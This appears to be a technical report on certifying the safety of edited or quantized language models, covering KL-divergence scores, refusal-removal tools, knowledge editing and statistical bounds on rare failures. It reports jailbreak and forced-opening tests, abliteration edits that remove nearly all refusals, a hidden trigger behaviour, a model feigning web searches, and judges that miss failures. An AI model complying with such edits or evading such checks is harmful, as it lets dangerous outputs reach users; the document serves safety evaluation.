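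Most of this spread comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.01. The second text would have far fewer flips for the same score. Solutions to school mathematics problems are closer to the second text, and Wikipedia prose is closer to the first.

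Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to ε at each token, so no root is needed after averaging. The flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2% of top choices have changed, on nearly any text. The difference between the two measures matters most to someone comparing two developers' reports. When two copies came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had changed more in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation.

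Felicio also registered predictions in advance and tested them on new data. On computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but the predicted multiplier for KL fell outside its tolerance for five of them. When three models outside the original study were compressed with production software, the ratio stayed in the expected range in 37 of 38 cases. In simulated compressions of one of these three models, it fell to 0.91 on code.

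The ratio comes out near one because compression disturbs logits in much the same way as random noise, not because the mathematics guarantees it. For the top token to change at some position, total variation there must be at least half the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. If those are 0.6 and 0.3, for example, a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.15. The resulting upper limit on the flip rate is loose, and a typical copy reached only 16% of it. Felicio expects the ratio to depart from one where a change doesn't resemble noise, and an edit that targets one behaviour is unlike noise by design. Felicio also warns that anyone using the ratio on fine-tuned models must check it first.

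A flip rate also gives every changed choice the same weight, so replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing "can't" with "can". The test text was mathematics, exam questions, encyclopedia articles and code, so the flip rates don't show whether any model had become more willing to help with something dangerous.

### What the changed choices do

Even on ordinary benchmarks, the number of answers that change does not determine how much the score changes. Nikolić and colleagues split the change in a quantized model's score into volume, the number of answers that switch between right and wrong, and direction, the share of those switches that are improvements. If 10 answers out of 100 switch, the score stays the same when 5 of the switches are improvements but falls by 8 points when only 1 is.

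Among the quantized models closest to the original, the rank correlation between KL and volume (which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.94 for versions of one model and 0.55 for versions of another. KL's correlations with the benchmark score itself were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. Replacing the mean KL on ordinary text with its 99th percentile, which picks out the most changed tokens, did not help, since the correlations with the benchmark score were then −0.11 and −0.21.

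The most careful evidence on refusals comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), which compares three small chat models with copies that store each weight in 4 bits. The average score was the likelihood that each copy lost, per token, on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. This score is closely related to forward KL but differs from it because the study used greedy decoding. One safety test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to stop a model from refusing. The other used 562 harmful requests and forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether the model would continue it.

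| 4-bit copy of | Likelihood lost on harmless replies (nats per token) | Change in compliance with jailbreak prompts | Change in harmful continuations after a forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.038 | −10.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.144 | −2.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.138 | +3.8 points | −1.6 points |

Only the −10.3 and the +6.2 were statistically significant. The Llama copy, which had the best likelihood score, shifted the most on jailbreak prompts. It became more cautious, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

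Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this. In the control copies, the real rounding error was shuffled or replaced with random noise of the same size. Under these controls, the two models that had shifted earlier moved by up to several points in either direction, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect. With the real error at half size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its likelihood was almost unchanged. The effect therefore depended on the pattern of the error, and an average score on harmless text can't distinguish one pattern from another.

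Kaya's 8-bit copies lost at most 0.002 nats per token, yet the verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced-opening test. The changes went both ways, so the overall rate of harmful replies hardly moved. A few changed verdicts are therefore weak evidence of an effect, and evaluators need to compare the overall rates. The size of the Qwen2.5 effect is uncertain. It was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels and 6.2 by those of a language-model judge, which tended to miss harm in replies cut off at the length limit.

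Other audits of compressed models have found much larger changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68.2 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. These results show that a model can perform well on benign material even when its refusals collapse, but they don't test KL directly, because Kadadekar measured quality by similarity to reference texts and by coherence.

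Compression can also undo an earlier edit. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantizing models restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that unlearning had removed.

### Refusal removal

Published measurements of refusal removal show that an edit can greatly change a model's behavior on prompts outside the scored set. Weidmann's documentation for *Heretic* (2025), one of the tools in Young's comparison, reports results for three published edits of Gemma 3 12B. The original model refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts, while each edited model refused 3. The edited models' KL divergences from the original on harmless prompts were 0.16, 0.45 and 1.04.

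The three edits therefore changed refusals by the same amount, but their scores differed by a factor of more than six. An evaluator who saw only the scores would rank the first edit as the safest, although all three models answer almost all the harmful prompts. If the counts reflect the refusal rates under sampling, then by the data-processing bound in the previous section, a fall from 97% to 3% requires a mean whole-response KL of at least 3.3 nats on the harmful prompts. All three edits must therefore have changed the model's responses by at least that much on these prompts, which the scores don't cover. Weidmann makes the more modest claim that the lower KL is a sign of less damage to the model's capabilities, and adds that such metrics can't replace human evaluation.

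Across different models, a lower score has even gone with a greater loss of refusals. In the eight models that Young edited with Heretic, KL on harmless prompts correlated at 0.87 with the number of refusals that remained. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest KL, 0.043, and refused 16 of 100 harmful prompts after the edit, while StableLM-2-12B had a KL of 1.605 and still refused 54. Young interprets this as some models resisting the edit, so that the tool disturbs them more but removes fewer refusals. Eight models with one run each can't establish a general rule.

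The score was also an unreliable guide to capability. Young had results from before and after the edit for three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | KL on harmless prompts (nats) | Harmful prompts still refused, of 100 | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 16 | −4.5 points |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 25 | −18.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 16 | −0.2 points |

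Mistral-7B had the highest KL of the three models but lost almost no accuracy, while Yi-1.5-9B had a lower KL and lost more than a quarter of its accuracy. The standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.3 points, so sampling noise can't explain Yi's loss, though it may account for part of DeepSeek's. The KL scores are measured only at the first token, so they can't reflect errors later in a solution.

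Something similar happened with an edit of Qwen3.5-27B, which its maker chose from a set of candidates partly because its KL on harmless prompts was only 0.034. The original model refused 35 of 39 test prompts, and the edited model refused none. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, also fell, from 40.3% to 35.3% under one scoring method and from 58.4% to 52.2% under another. A cruder edit of the same model, made without any KL screening, lost only slightly more accuracy. A likely reason is that questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the ones the model used to refuse, while the screening prompts were not.

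### Knowledge editing

For years, people who edit facts in a model mostly measured side effects without comparing the edited model with the original. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the usual tests are faulty, and they propose KL divergence as the baseline for a better one.

The usual tests take a question that the edit shouldn't affect and check the edited model against an answer written by people. One test requires the model to rank each word of that answer first. A second test, for edits that replace one fact with another, checks only that the model still prefers the old answer to the new one on a neighbouring question.

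Liu and colleagues ran such tests on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset. The model's answer agreed with the reference on only about 33% of the questions. On those questions, it reproduced the reference wording 0.5% of the time, because "MIT" is marked wrong when the reference says "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the questions where the model did not know the reference answer, it still scored 37.6% when graded token by token, because a model that has read "Massachusetts" can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the question.

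Measuring KL between the original and edited models at the end of the question avoids all three faults. The original model's behaviour is the standard, so errors in the dataset no longer matter. No particular wording has to match, and the models make their predictions before seeing any of the answer. Liu and colleagues also suggest a version that is easier to interpret, which is the percentage of the original model's top one, five or ten next tokens that are also in the edited model's corresponding list.

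To compare the measures, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT while varying the strength of a penalty that protects other knowledge. As the penalty increased ten-thousandfold, KL fell steadily from 0.552 to 0.015, while the exact-match score stayed between 22.2% and 23.8% and the preference score between 87.1% and 89.7%. Every edited model scored higher on exact match than the unedited one, which scored 21.3%. A developer relying on these two older scores could have reported no side effects at any setting.

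The proposal is an improvement, but the experiment shows only that KL detects change in the model. It compared KL with the size of the disturbance that the penalty is there to limit, so both measured how much the model had changed, and neither measured how many facts it had lost. An edit that made the model open its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" would raise the KL without harming the model's knowledge. The measurement also covers only one token position, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this misses changes later in an answer.

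A low KL can also mean that an edit did very little. On one of the two datasets, WISE had the lowest KL, at 0.09 compared with 0.43 for MEMIT, but only 18.0% of its intended edits took effect, compared with 97.4% for MEMIT. A locality score should therefore be reported with the edit success rate. On the other dataset, WISE had a higher KL than MEMIT, at 1.75 compared with 0.59, so the score depends on the test questions as much as on the method.

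### Large effects from a few tokens

These studies average over many token positions, but some changes depend on only a few of them. Further training, which also changes a model's weights, provides the clearest example. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Using problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, they compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way.

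The base model solved about 8% of the 2024 problems, while the version trained with SimpleRL solved 25.5% and the version trained with DAPO, a less restrictive method, solved 44.8%. The team then had the base model and each trained version predict every token of the trained version's solutions, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions. This symmetric relative of KL compares each model's prediction with the average of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

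To test whether the few remaining positions explained the improvement, the team let the trained model write its solutions but drew the next token from the base model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. Changing about 5% of the tokens this way, or 29 per solution, reduced SimpleRL's accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. For DAPO, changing about 10% reduced it from 44.8% to below 8.5%. In the reverse experiment, the base model wrote the solutions, took only 3.9% of its tokens from the SimpleRL version, and solved more than 25% of the problems. Most of the substituted tokens looked like reasonable choices to a human reader.

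A per-token average can make such a concentrated change look negligible. If 98% of positions had no divergence and the other 2% averaged 0.5 nats of KL, the mean would be 0.01 nats. The experiment concerned mathematical skill, so it doesn't show that changes in safety are equally concentrated. The team also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, spread the changes over many more tokens.

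A change can be concentrated on a few inputs as well as on a few tokens. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* that perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, was 0.43% higher on average for 18 edited models, but that a hidden behaviour appeared on about 99% of inputs containing its trigger.

### Where the score does catch damage

A high score is a better reason to reject an edit than a low score is to approve one. Among the quantized models furthest from the original in Nikolić and colleagues' study, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores. The rank correlation was −0.80 for versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a KL above 0.064 nats, and −0.94 for versions of the coding model Devstral-Small-2-24B with a KL above 0.027 nats. Many of these models stored their weights in only two or three bits, and their performance had clearly suffered.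 Over each full set of models, perplexity predicted benchmark scores about as well as KL did. The two cut-offs describe these sets of models, and Nikolić and colleagues do not offer them as general pass marks.

KL has also detected a failure that two older tests, token-by-token accuracy and exact match, missed. After an edit with RLedit, one of the ten methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison of knowledge edits, the model's top next token matched the original's on only 1.65% of the ZsRE questions that the edit should not have affected. The KL was 3.51 nats, the highest of any method on that dataset. Yet token-by-token accuracy was 36.7%, close to the unedited model's 38.6%, and the exact-match score had risen from 0.2% to 5.0%.

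Before rejecting an edit on a high score, the evaluator should check that both models ran with the same settings. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, obtained KL values of 0.40 to 0.49 for five edited versions of Gemma-2-27B. This model's design caps certain internal values. The original ran with the cap, but the software running the edited versions ignored it, so the scores reflected that mismatch rather than the edits.

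There is also evidence that KL predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL from the base model strongly predicted forgetting across several training methods. It measured KL on the new task, where the training had its main effect, and not on unrelated benign prompts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and performance loss on other tasks. When it compared two forms of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL did not always cause more forgetting.

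## Bounding rare failures by random testing

An evaluator can count failures directly instead of using the divergence score, by drawing many prompts at random from the certificate's distribution and sampling one response to each from the edited model. If the prompts are independent and the judge is accurate, the number of failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, however the edit changed the weights. The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to that limit.

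### When no test fails

If the edited model fails on 1% of prompts, a random prompt has a 0.99 probability of not triggering a failure. A test of 100 independent random prompts, the size of the developer's sample, would therefore find no failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The limit comes from the same calculation in reverse. If the failure rate is p, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator rules out any rate for which this probability is below 5%, and the largest rate left is

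U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is very close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 100 clean tests the limit is 2.95%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean tests. The weapons certificate from the opening case has a limit of 1 in 10,000, which requires 29,956 clean tests.

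A service that receives 10 million prompts a day and can tolerate 10 failures a day has a limit of one failure per million prompts, so the evaluator needs about 3 million tests without a failure. At 500 tokens per response, that is 1.5 billion tokens, roughly what the service generates in seven hours. A company of that size can afford the computing, but people or an automated grader must also judge the 3 million responses.

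Each test uses a new prompt and a new response, so the limit covers rare inputs and rare outputs together, but it doesn't show which of them is causing failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* points out that when sampling finds no harmful response, the lower end of the interval is zero. This result can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the limit.

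The test also often rejects models that meet the requirement. A model that fails on one prompt in 3 million has a third of the failure rate the service allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. A model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58 million to pass 95% of the time.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the calculation to any number of failures. If k of n tests fail, the upper limit is the rate U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

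Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Setting k to zero gives the earlier formula.

| Failures found | Tests needed for a limit of one in a million | Observed failures per million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 0.21 |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 0.39 |
| 10 | 16.96 million | 0.59 |

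A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good model. With 17 million tests and up to ten failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2.75 million would pass 95% of the time.

The evaluator must choose the number of tests before she sees any results. Suppose she plans 3 million, finds one failure, and extends the test to 4.74 million because one failure is acceptable at that size in the table. A model that fails exactly once in a million prompts now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that anyone who lets the results decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure, which stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

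### Limits for divergence scores

An evaluator can also use random prompts to put a margin of error on an average divergence, but only if the divergence has a maximum. KL divergence has no maximum, so no method can give a valid upper limit for its mean without further assumptions.

Suppose the KL is 0.01 nats on each of 100 random prompts, and some method uses this sample to compute an upper limit L on the true mean. Now imagine an edit with a KL of 0.01 on 99.9% of prompts and 1,000 × L on the rest. Its mean KL is above L, but 100 random prompts would all have a KL of 0.01 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the method's limit would be too low at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for any finite L. The usual margin of two standard errors would be zero here because the 100 values are identical.

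In practice logits are finite, so the KL at a single token has a maximum, but it can be too large to give a tight limit. If the maximum were 50 nats, no valid 95% limit from those 100 prompts could be below about 1.5 nats, because an edit that pushed just under 3% of prompts to the maximum would have more than a 5% chance of affecting none of the 100 tested.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 95% confidence, the true mean is at most the sample mean plus √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of prompts sampled. For 10,000 prompts this margin is 0.012. If the measured mean is 0.02, the edit has changed the overall rate of any behaviour by at most 3.2 percentage points, with the same 95% confidence. *COIN* (2025), a method for choosing which of a model's answers to accept, offers Hoeffding's bound as an alternative to Clopper–Pearson.

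This works for whole responses too. The evaluator samples one response per prompt from the original model and computes max(0, 1 − q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models give that response. The result lies between 0 and 1, and its average is the total variation.

Hoeffding's limit suits common behaviours better than rare ones. Shrinking its margin to 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million prompts, while 29,956 tests without a failure are enough to set a limit of the same size on one named kind of failure. The larger sample gives a limit that covers every behaviour at once.

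### What to report beside the mean

An evaluator who can't bound the mean KL can still bound the percentiles of KL. If she draws 299 prompts at random, the chance that all of them fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So with 95% confidence, the largest KL in the sample is at least as high as the 99th percentile, which means no more than 1% of all prompts have a larger one. Bounding the 99.9th percentile in the same way takes 2,995 prompts. This method uses only the order of the values, so it works even though KL is unbounded.

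The largest value across the developer's 100 prompts would bound only the 97th percentile. If one strange prompt sets the maximum, the evaluator can use the second-largest value instead, but she then needs 473 prompts to bound the 99th percentile.

Suppose the largest whole-response forward KL among 299 prompts is 0.05 nats. By the earlier formula, a behaviour that the original model never showed has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%, on at least 99% of prompts. On the rest, it could have any probability. If each prompt's KL is only a noisy estimate, the percentile limit applies to the estimates, not the true values.

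Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over the worst fraction of cases, such as the 1% of prompts with the highest KL. Unlike a percentile, it reflects how high the KL is beyond the cutoff. Suppose two edits both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats. The first has a KL of 0.01 nats on every prompt. The second is the edit constructed earlier, which leaves most prompts unaffected but produces a new behaviour with probability 0.9 on 0.43% of prompts. The average KL over the worst 1% of prompts is 0.01 nats for the first edit and 1 nat for the second.

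Estimating this average takes far more prompts than estimating the mean, because only the worst fraction contributes. For the worst 1%, a sample of 100 prompts supplies one value, and there is a 65% chance that the second edit changed none of the sampled prompts. A sample of 10,000 would supply 100 values and include about 43 changed prompts.

For KL, the average of the worst 1% is as hard to bound as the mean, because a few unseen prompts could have arbitrarily large values. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the evaluator can bound the same average using the percentile method. If the largest value among 2,995 prompts is 0.05, then at 95% confidence at most 0.1% of prompts exceed 0.05. Those prompts make up at most a tenth of the worst 1%, so the worst 1% average at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

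### Drawing prompts from real use

The most direct way to get prompts that resemble real use is to take them from the logs of an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They sample past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

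Across 60 pairs of a release and a type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual log rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

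A confidence interval doesn't account for differences between the test software and the live system. In their largest error for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the two systems. With those differences removed, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

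Models are also less likely to recognise real prompts as a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations. Evaluators outside the company don't have its logs. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

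Williams and colleagues also limited the rate of failures that nobody had named in advance. They assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out, at 95% confidence, any new kind with a rate above 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If they had tested for one named failure with a perfect judge and found no cases in 700,000 conversations, the limit would have been about 1 in 230,000.

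### Oversampling the risky prompts

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, so Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for such cases. The evaluator divides prompts into categories, tests more of the risky ones than their share of traffic, and weights each category's failure rate by its true share. (Importance sampling applies the same reweighting to individual samples.)

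Suppose weapons questions make up 1 in 1,000 prompts, so a random sample of 3 million would contain about 3,000 of them. If the model can fail only on these questions, then keeping its overall failure rate below one in a million requires keeping its failure rate on weapons questions below 1 in 1,000. Testing 2,995 weapons questions without a failure is enough to establish that limit, which is about a thousandth of the tests needed when sampling from all prompts.

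That saving depends entirely on assuming that the other 99.9% of prompts are safe. To test that assumption, an evaluator needs about 3 million clean tests on those prompts, as many as she needed without stratifying. Each group's failure rate is weighted by its share of all prompts, so if she tests 10,000 prompts from each group, one failure on a weapons question adds 1 in 10 million to the estimated overall rate, while one failure on any other prompt adds almost 1 in 10,000. Stratifying is a good way to measure a danger when the evaluator knows which prompts trigger it, but it saves little when an edit may have changed the model's behavior on unexpected prompts, or when the program that sorts the prompts puts some dangerous ones in the wrong group.

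### Running both models on the same prompts

To certify that the edited model is no worse than the original, the evaluator should give both models the same prompts. Suppose the original fails on 20 of 10,000 prompts and the edited model fails on 30. If the models had answered separate samples, a gap at least this large in the original's favor would arise by chance about one time in ten even if their failure rates were equal.

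With shared prompts, she can set aside the ones where both models fail. If there are 18 of those, the edited model alone fails on 12 prompts and the original alone on 2. If the models were equally safe, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more would go against the edited model only 0.6% of the time. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves and reuse their benchmarks, uses this idea to get an exact bound, applying Clopper–Pearson to the cases where the old and new results differ. Here the bound implies that at least 61% of changes are for the worse.

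Pairing helps when particular prompts tend to cause failures. A rare output can occur on any prompt, so two models would hardly ever produce one on the same prompt, leaving few shared failures to exclude.

### How a clean result can mislead

Testing many candidates on the same prompts can produce a clean result by luck. Suppose a developer tries 50 edits, each with a true failure rate of 1%, on the same 299 prompts. Each edit has about a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. For a fixed list of 50 candidates, the developer can correct for this by requiring 99.9% confidence for each, which takes 688 clean tests instead of 299. A search that uses earlier results to design later candidates still needs fresh prompts, and if an edit does worse on them, that is a sign it was fitted to the old ones.

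A judge can miss real failures or flag harmless responses, and false alarms are easier to correct. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, a test of 30,000 prompts will produce about 30 false alarms, few enough for a person to read. Without that check, the evaluator has to distinguish real failures, which she limits to 1 in 10,000, from false alarms that are ten times as frequent as that limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the corrected pass mark as f + (s − f) · α, where α is the tolerated failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake. For s = 0.8 and f = 0.001, the pass mark is 0.00108. Even if f were known exactly, a model that never failed would need about 420,000 tests for an even chance of passing.

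Missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the model look safer than it is. If a judge catches a random 80% of failures, the number of clean tests needed rises from 30,000 to about 37,400. But judges often miss whole categories of failure. If those failures occur more often than the tolerance allows, the model can pass any number of tests and still be unsafe.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which would suggest a failure rate below 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate missed them partly because a setup error made it respond only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and ignore the possible bugs that the judging model had noted in 125 of 220 conversations.

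The standard correction for judge error can't fix such a result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corrected rate as (judged rate − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of real failures the judge flags and f is the share of acceptable responses it flags. If the judge never flags anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The evaluator can estimate s only from real failures that people have labeled, and those failures should come from the edited model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons of two models are biased when the judge errs differently on each. Suppose both models fail 2% of the time, but the judge catches 90% of the original's failures and 60% of the edited model's. With no false positives, the judged rates are 1.8% and 1.2%, so the edit appears to have made the model safer.

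Dependence between prompts reduces the effective sample size. If a program writes 3 million prompts from 3,000 templates, and failure depends only on the template, the evaluator has effectively run 3,000 tests and can claim a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The same problem arises in logs when a few users send much of the traffic. The usual sign is that failures cluster by template or user, and the simplest fix is to draw one prompt from each template or user.

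*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when runs may be correlated and prior evidence is weak, more clean runs can lower a cautious assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. This can happen because a long clean record is consistent with the runs being copies of one another and the failure rate being just above the limit, and it makes other explanations less likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that under different prior beliefs, a cautious assessor's confidence stays close to what it would be if the tests were independent.

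How people use a model also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent traffic. They also repeat the measurement after release, which would reveal that a limit no longer holds. Old logs can't reveal failures that depend on a new tool, because no earlier user had it.

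### Very low failure rates

Engineers met these limits decades ago in aircraft software, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), argue that testing can't establish this. If an assessor has no prior opinion and a program has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give a program even odds of running a billion hours without failure, she would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate that if the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies running at once would take an expected 114 years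 to produce one failure.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. This makes it feasible to test for a failure rate of one in a million. Testing for one in a billion would take 3 billion prompts without a failure, equal to 300 days of traffic for the service with 10 million daily prompts, and usage would change in the meantime. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. For language models, checking outputs probably limits testing more than generating them does.

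One response is to require less reliability from the software itself. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software and relied on separate protective systems for the rest. Similarly, with a filter that blocks 99% of harmful responses, the service could accept a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 tests to establish instead of 3 million. However, the filter must block 99% of the edited model's own harmful responses. In experiments, independently written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together.

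The other response is to use what is already known. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies a system whose replacement is thought to be at least as good, a situation close to that of an edited model. It calculates the worst conclusion consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10 tests without a failure, the new system's expected failure rate is at most 0.51%. An assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need about 190 such tests to reach that figure.

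The advantage fades as testing continues. After 1,000 clean tests the worst-case expected failure rate is 0.104%, and it never falls below 0.1%, the limit she had for the old system. This lower bound disappears if she has some confidence that both systems are perfect, but a model that samples from a softmax gives every response some probability, so its failure rate is almost never exactly zero. An evaluator who has shown only that the original model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts therefore can't use that record to certify that the edited model fails less than once in 10,000.

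She also needs grounds for the 90%. A record of similar edits gives some support, but by a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, 20 successes in 20 edits imply only a 95% chance that the next edit will succeed, even if it really is similar. They warn that small changes to software are not reliably safe, and that in some large systems a fix is eventually as likely to do harm as good. The same caution seems to apply to model weights, since the refusals of Kaya's 4-bit copies depended on the exact pattern of the rounding error.

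## Estimating how often a given prompt yields a harmful response

Random testing draws a new prompt each time, but an evaluator may also want to know how often the edited model complies with one particular prompt, such as a plain request for weapons instructions. If the model complies once in 10,000 responses, the evaluator needs about a million responses to measure that rate to within 10%. Importance sampling can cut this to a few hundred by drawing responses from a different model that complies more often and then correcting for the difference. However, the resulting estimate can be half the true rate and still have a small error bar, so importance sampling is better at showing that an edit is dangerous than at showing that one is safe.

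### Learning about one model from another's responses

Write q(x) for the probability that the edited model gives response x to the prompt, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if not. Take a second model, called the proposal model, that gives x with probability r(x). Multiplying and dividing by r(x) leaves the probability of harm, P, unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) · h(x) = Σ r(x) · [q(x)/r(x)] · h(x).

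The last sum is an average over the proposal model's responses, so the evaluator samples n responses from that model, weights each one by q(x)/r(x), adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. A response that the proposal model gives 2,000 times as often as the edited model counts as 1/2,000 of a response. She can compute each weight exactly by running both models over the response and multiplying each model's token probabilities to get q(x) and r(x).

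The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is P, as long as the proposal model gives some probability to every harmful response the edited model can produce. Common sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can break this condition, so she should turn them off in the proposal model.

The number of samples needed depends on the variance. With plain sampling, the relative standard error after n samples is √((1 − P)/(nP)). When P is 1 in 10,000, this falls to 10% after 999,900 samples. Suppose instead that the proposal model gives a harmful response with probability 0.2, and that every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The same formula then applies with 0.2 in place of P, and the error falls to 10% after 400 samples.

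Real weights vary. If R is the proposal model's probability of harm, and c is the standard deviation of the harmful responses' weights divided by their mean, the relative variance is

[(1 + c²)/R − 1] / n.

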